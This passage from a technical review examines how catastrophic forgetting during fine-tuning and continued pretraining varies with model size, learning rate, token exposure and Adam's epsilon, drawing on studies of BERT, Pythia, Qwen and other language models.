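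The rare feature also has to survive between its appearances. Once a wide encoder has fitted the common tasks, their small errors produce small updates, which leave the rare feature intact. In a narrow encoder, the common tasks keep competing for space. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for intervals that reached at least 1,280 updates and then bringing it back. Small models learned a little of the task each time it appeared and forgot it before the next, while large models built on what they had kept. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights behaved similarly when the researchers mixed new tasks into their pretraining text.

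Sequential fine-tuning is the extreme case, where an old task never comes back. Training doesn't restore a lost feature, so an old feature survives only if the new tasks leave room for it. Five classification tasks with 33 classes in total seem unlikely to fill the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's output, but they could come closer to filling BERT-tiny's 128.

### New text per weight

Most studies that compare sizes give every model the same amount of new data, so larger models receive less of it per weight. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that this makes large models look more stable than they are. They continued pretraining several English-language models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. The table shows their results for the Pythia models, which share a design and pretraining text. "Tokens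 per weight" counts only the new Korean text.

| Weights | New tokens per weight | Rise in error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.247 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.10 |

A nat is a unit of prediction error. A rise of 0.10 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 10% on average, and a rise of 1.45 means that it falls to less than a quarter of what it was. (The 160-million model's figure comes from a reduced learning rate. At the rate that was best for learning Korean, its error rose by 3.1.)

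Han and colleagues point out that this table can't separate the effects of size and exposure because the two change together. When they gave the two largest models 160 million tokens, forgetting continued to grow. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens, it rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in the 12-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the large models had forgotten little because they were "underfed", and that their forgetting was only delayed.

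Their results can be roughly compared at similar exposure, measured in tokens per weight. The 6.9-billion model had been trained on 0.023 tokens per weight after 160 million tokens, close to the 0.028 of the 1.4-billion model after 40 million. Its error had risen by 0.31 nats, against 0.47 for the smaller model. The smaller model forgot more than four times as much after the same number of tokens, but only about one and a half times as much at similar exposure, so exposure seems to explain much of the gap. The rest may be a real effect of size or a result of the learning rate, which was 0.0001 for the smaller model and 0.00003 for the larger.

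Other differences between models can outweigh both. OLMo-2-1B lost 1.14 nats, more than twice as much as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, with nearly the same exposure. Its learning rate was three times as high.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured how much early training on one kind of data hampers later learning of another, which is the reverse of forgetting. In small image networks all trained on the same data, the handicap shrank sharply with width. The groups of units most active in the two phases also overlapped less in wider networks, as one would expect if these have spare units for new material. But language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, with more training text for the larger ones, all learned English less well if they had first trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish.

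The five-collection benchmark for BERT uses a lot of training data by this standard. With inputs cut to 128 tokens, its 575,000 texts contain up to 74 million tokens, or 0.67 for each of BERT-base's weights, 0.22 for BERT-large and 17 for BERT-tiny. BERT-large received about as many tokens per weight as the Pythia model that forgot the most. The figures aren't quite comparable, since a language model learns from every token and a classifier gets only one label per text. Still, every BERT size trained on the same texts, so BERT-large's small advantage may partly reflect its fewer tokens per weight.

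### Drifting output weights

Han and colleagues also froze one group of weights at a time and reran the training to find which weights were responsible for the forgetting. In five of their models, freezing the least active part of the output layer reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without hurting the learning of Korean. A language model's output layer has one row of weights per token, just as a classifier's has one per class. Most of the damage they found in the output layer was in rows for tokens that rarely occur in Korean text.

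Their explanation extends the arithmetic for BERT's old class vectors. A token that never appears as the right answer gets only small pushes away from the current text, always in a similar direction. Adam divides the running average of a weight's updates, *m*, by their typical size, which is the square root of a second running average, *v*:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

If the gradients are tiny but consistent, *m* and √*v* have nearly the same magnitude, and the weight moves by almost the full learning rate η. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 0.00000001. With that value, a weight whose √*v* is 0.00000005 moves by 83% of η. Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output layer only, which cuts the same step to 0.05% of η and hardly affects weights with large gradients.

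A fix for the problem in the output layer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. It was as effective in the two largest Pythia models as in the smaller ones, so the problem does not go away as models get larger.

The same drift should occur in a BERT that uses one output layer for all tasks. Under plain gradient descent, updates to an old class vector shrink as the model stops predicting that class, but under Adam they need not. Raising Adam's ε on the five text collections would be an easy way to test this. It wouldn't change the probe scores directly, but it might close some of the gap between probe accuracy and observed accuracy.

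### One training recipe for seven models

The trend with size is harder to see in large chat models. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained each of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical data, then tested them on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, style and instruction-following. They trained every model for one pass with the same settings and scored it by how much its results changed from before this training.

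The study found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. Where size did make a difference, larger models mostly forgot less. Smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources, and the losses in mathematics were mainly in the small and medium models. Model family mattered more than size. After training on legal instructions and answers, the share of relevant content that Qwen models included in their replies fell by 0.9%, compared with 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma.

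The seven models come from three families, so few pairs differ only in size, and pretraining can differ even within a family. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model also has a different design, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Using the same training recipe for every model probably adds noise too, since a learning rate that is mild for one model can be harsh for another.

CapTrack also counts any harmful drift in behavior, such as shorter answers or less formatting, as forgetting. A model may well write shorter answers because the new data contain short ones. A larger model can learn that style as easily as a small one, so there is no reason to expect spare capacity to prevent the drift.

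Earlier evidence is just as divided, or later papers have made it seem so. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo, Yang and colleagues as finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Lee describes the study the same way and gives the models' sizes as 1 to 7 billion weights. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that scaling up makes models more robust.

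### Many training recipes for one model

Shenfeld and colleagues kept the language model the same and varied the training, the reverse of CapTrack. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings for each. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, as in all the BERT experiments. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. For each method they plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on general benchmarks and traced the frontier, as Ramasesh and colleagues had done for images.

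Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained accuracy on the new task by losing it on the old ones. Forgetting tracked how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

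where π₀ is the original model, π the trained one, *x* an input from the new task and *y* a possible answer. In a small image network, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models the divergence explained 71%.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning is the cause of forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two groups of settings. With the lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. On a science task, choosing the settings by new-task accuracy alone gained 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 on the older abilities. A test that uses only one group of settings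 can therefore make the same model look forgetful or stable, depending on which settings are chosen.

Joshi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice the size, and the main findings held. Aggressive settings still caused severe forgetting, while gentler ones gave similar gains with little or no forgetting. The researchers conclude that limited capacity alone doesn't explain catastrophic forgetting. Two sizes from one family are too few to rule out a gradual benefit from scale, but in this range the learning rate clearly matters more than doubling the number of weights.

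Most of the damage was in tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests were comparatively stable. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model can no longer express. New output layers serve the same purpose for encoders.

The divergence measure is harder to transfer to BERT, because a pretrained BERT has no output layer for a new classification task and so makes no predictions on that task to compare with later ones. The learning-rate result should transfer, since Adam and supervised fine-tuning are standard for BERT too. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues drew frontiers for the BERT sizes, and the differences they found are a few points, smaller than the effect Joshi and colleagues got from changing the settings of one model.
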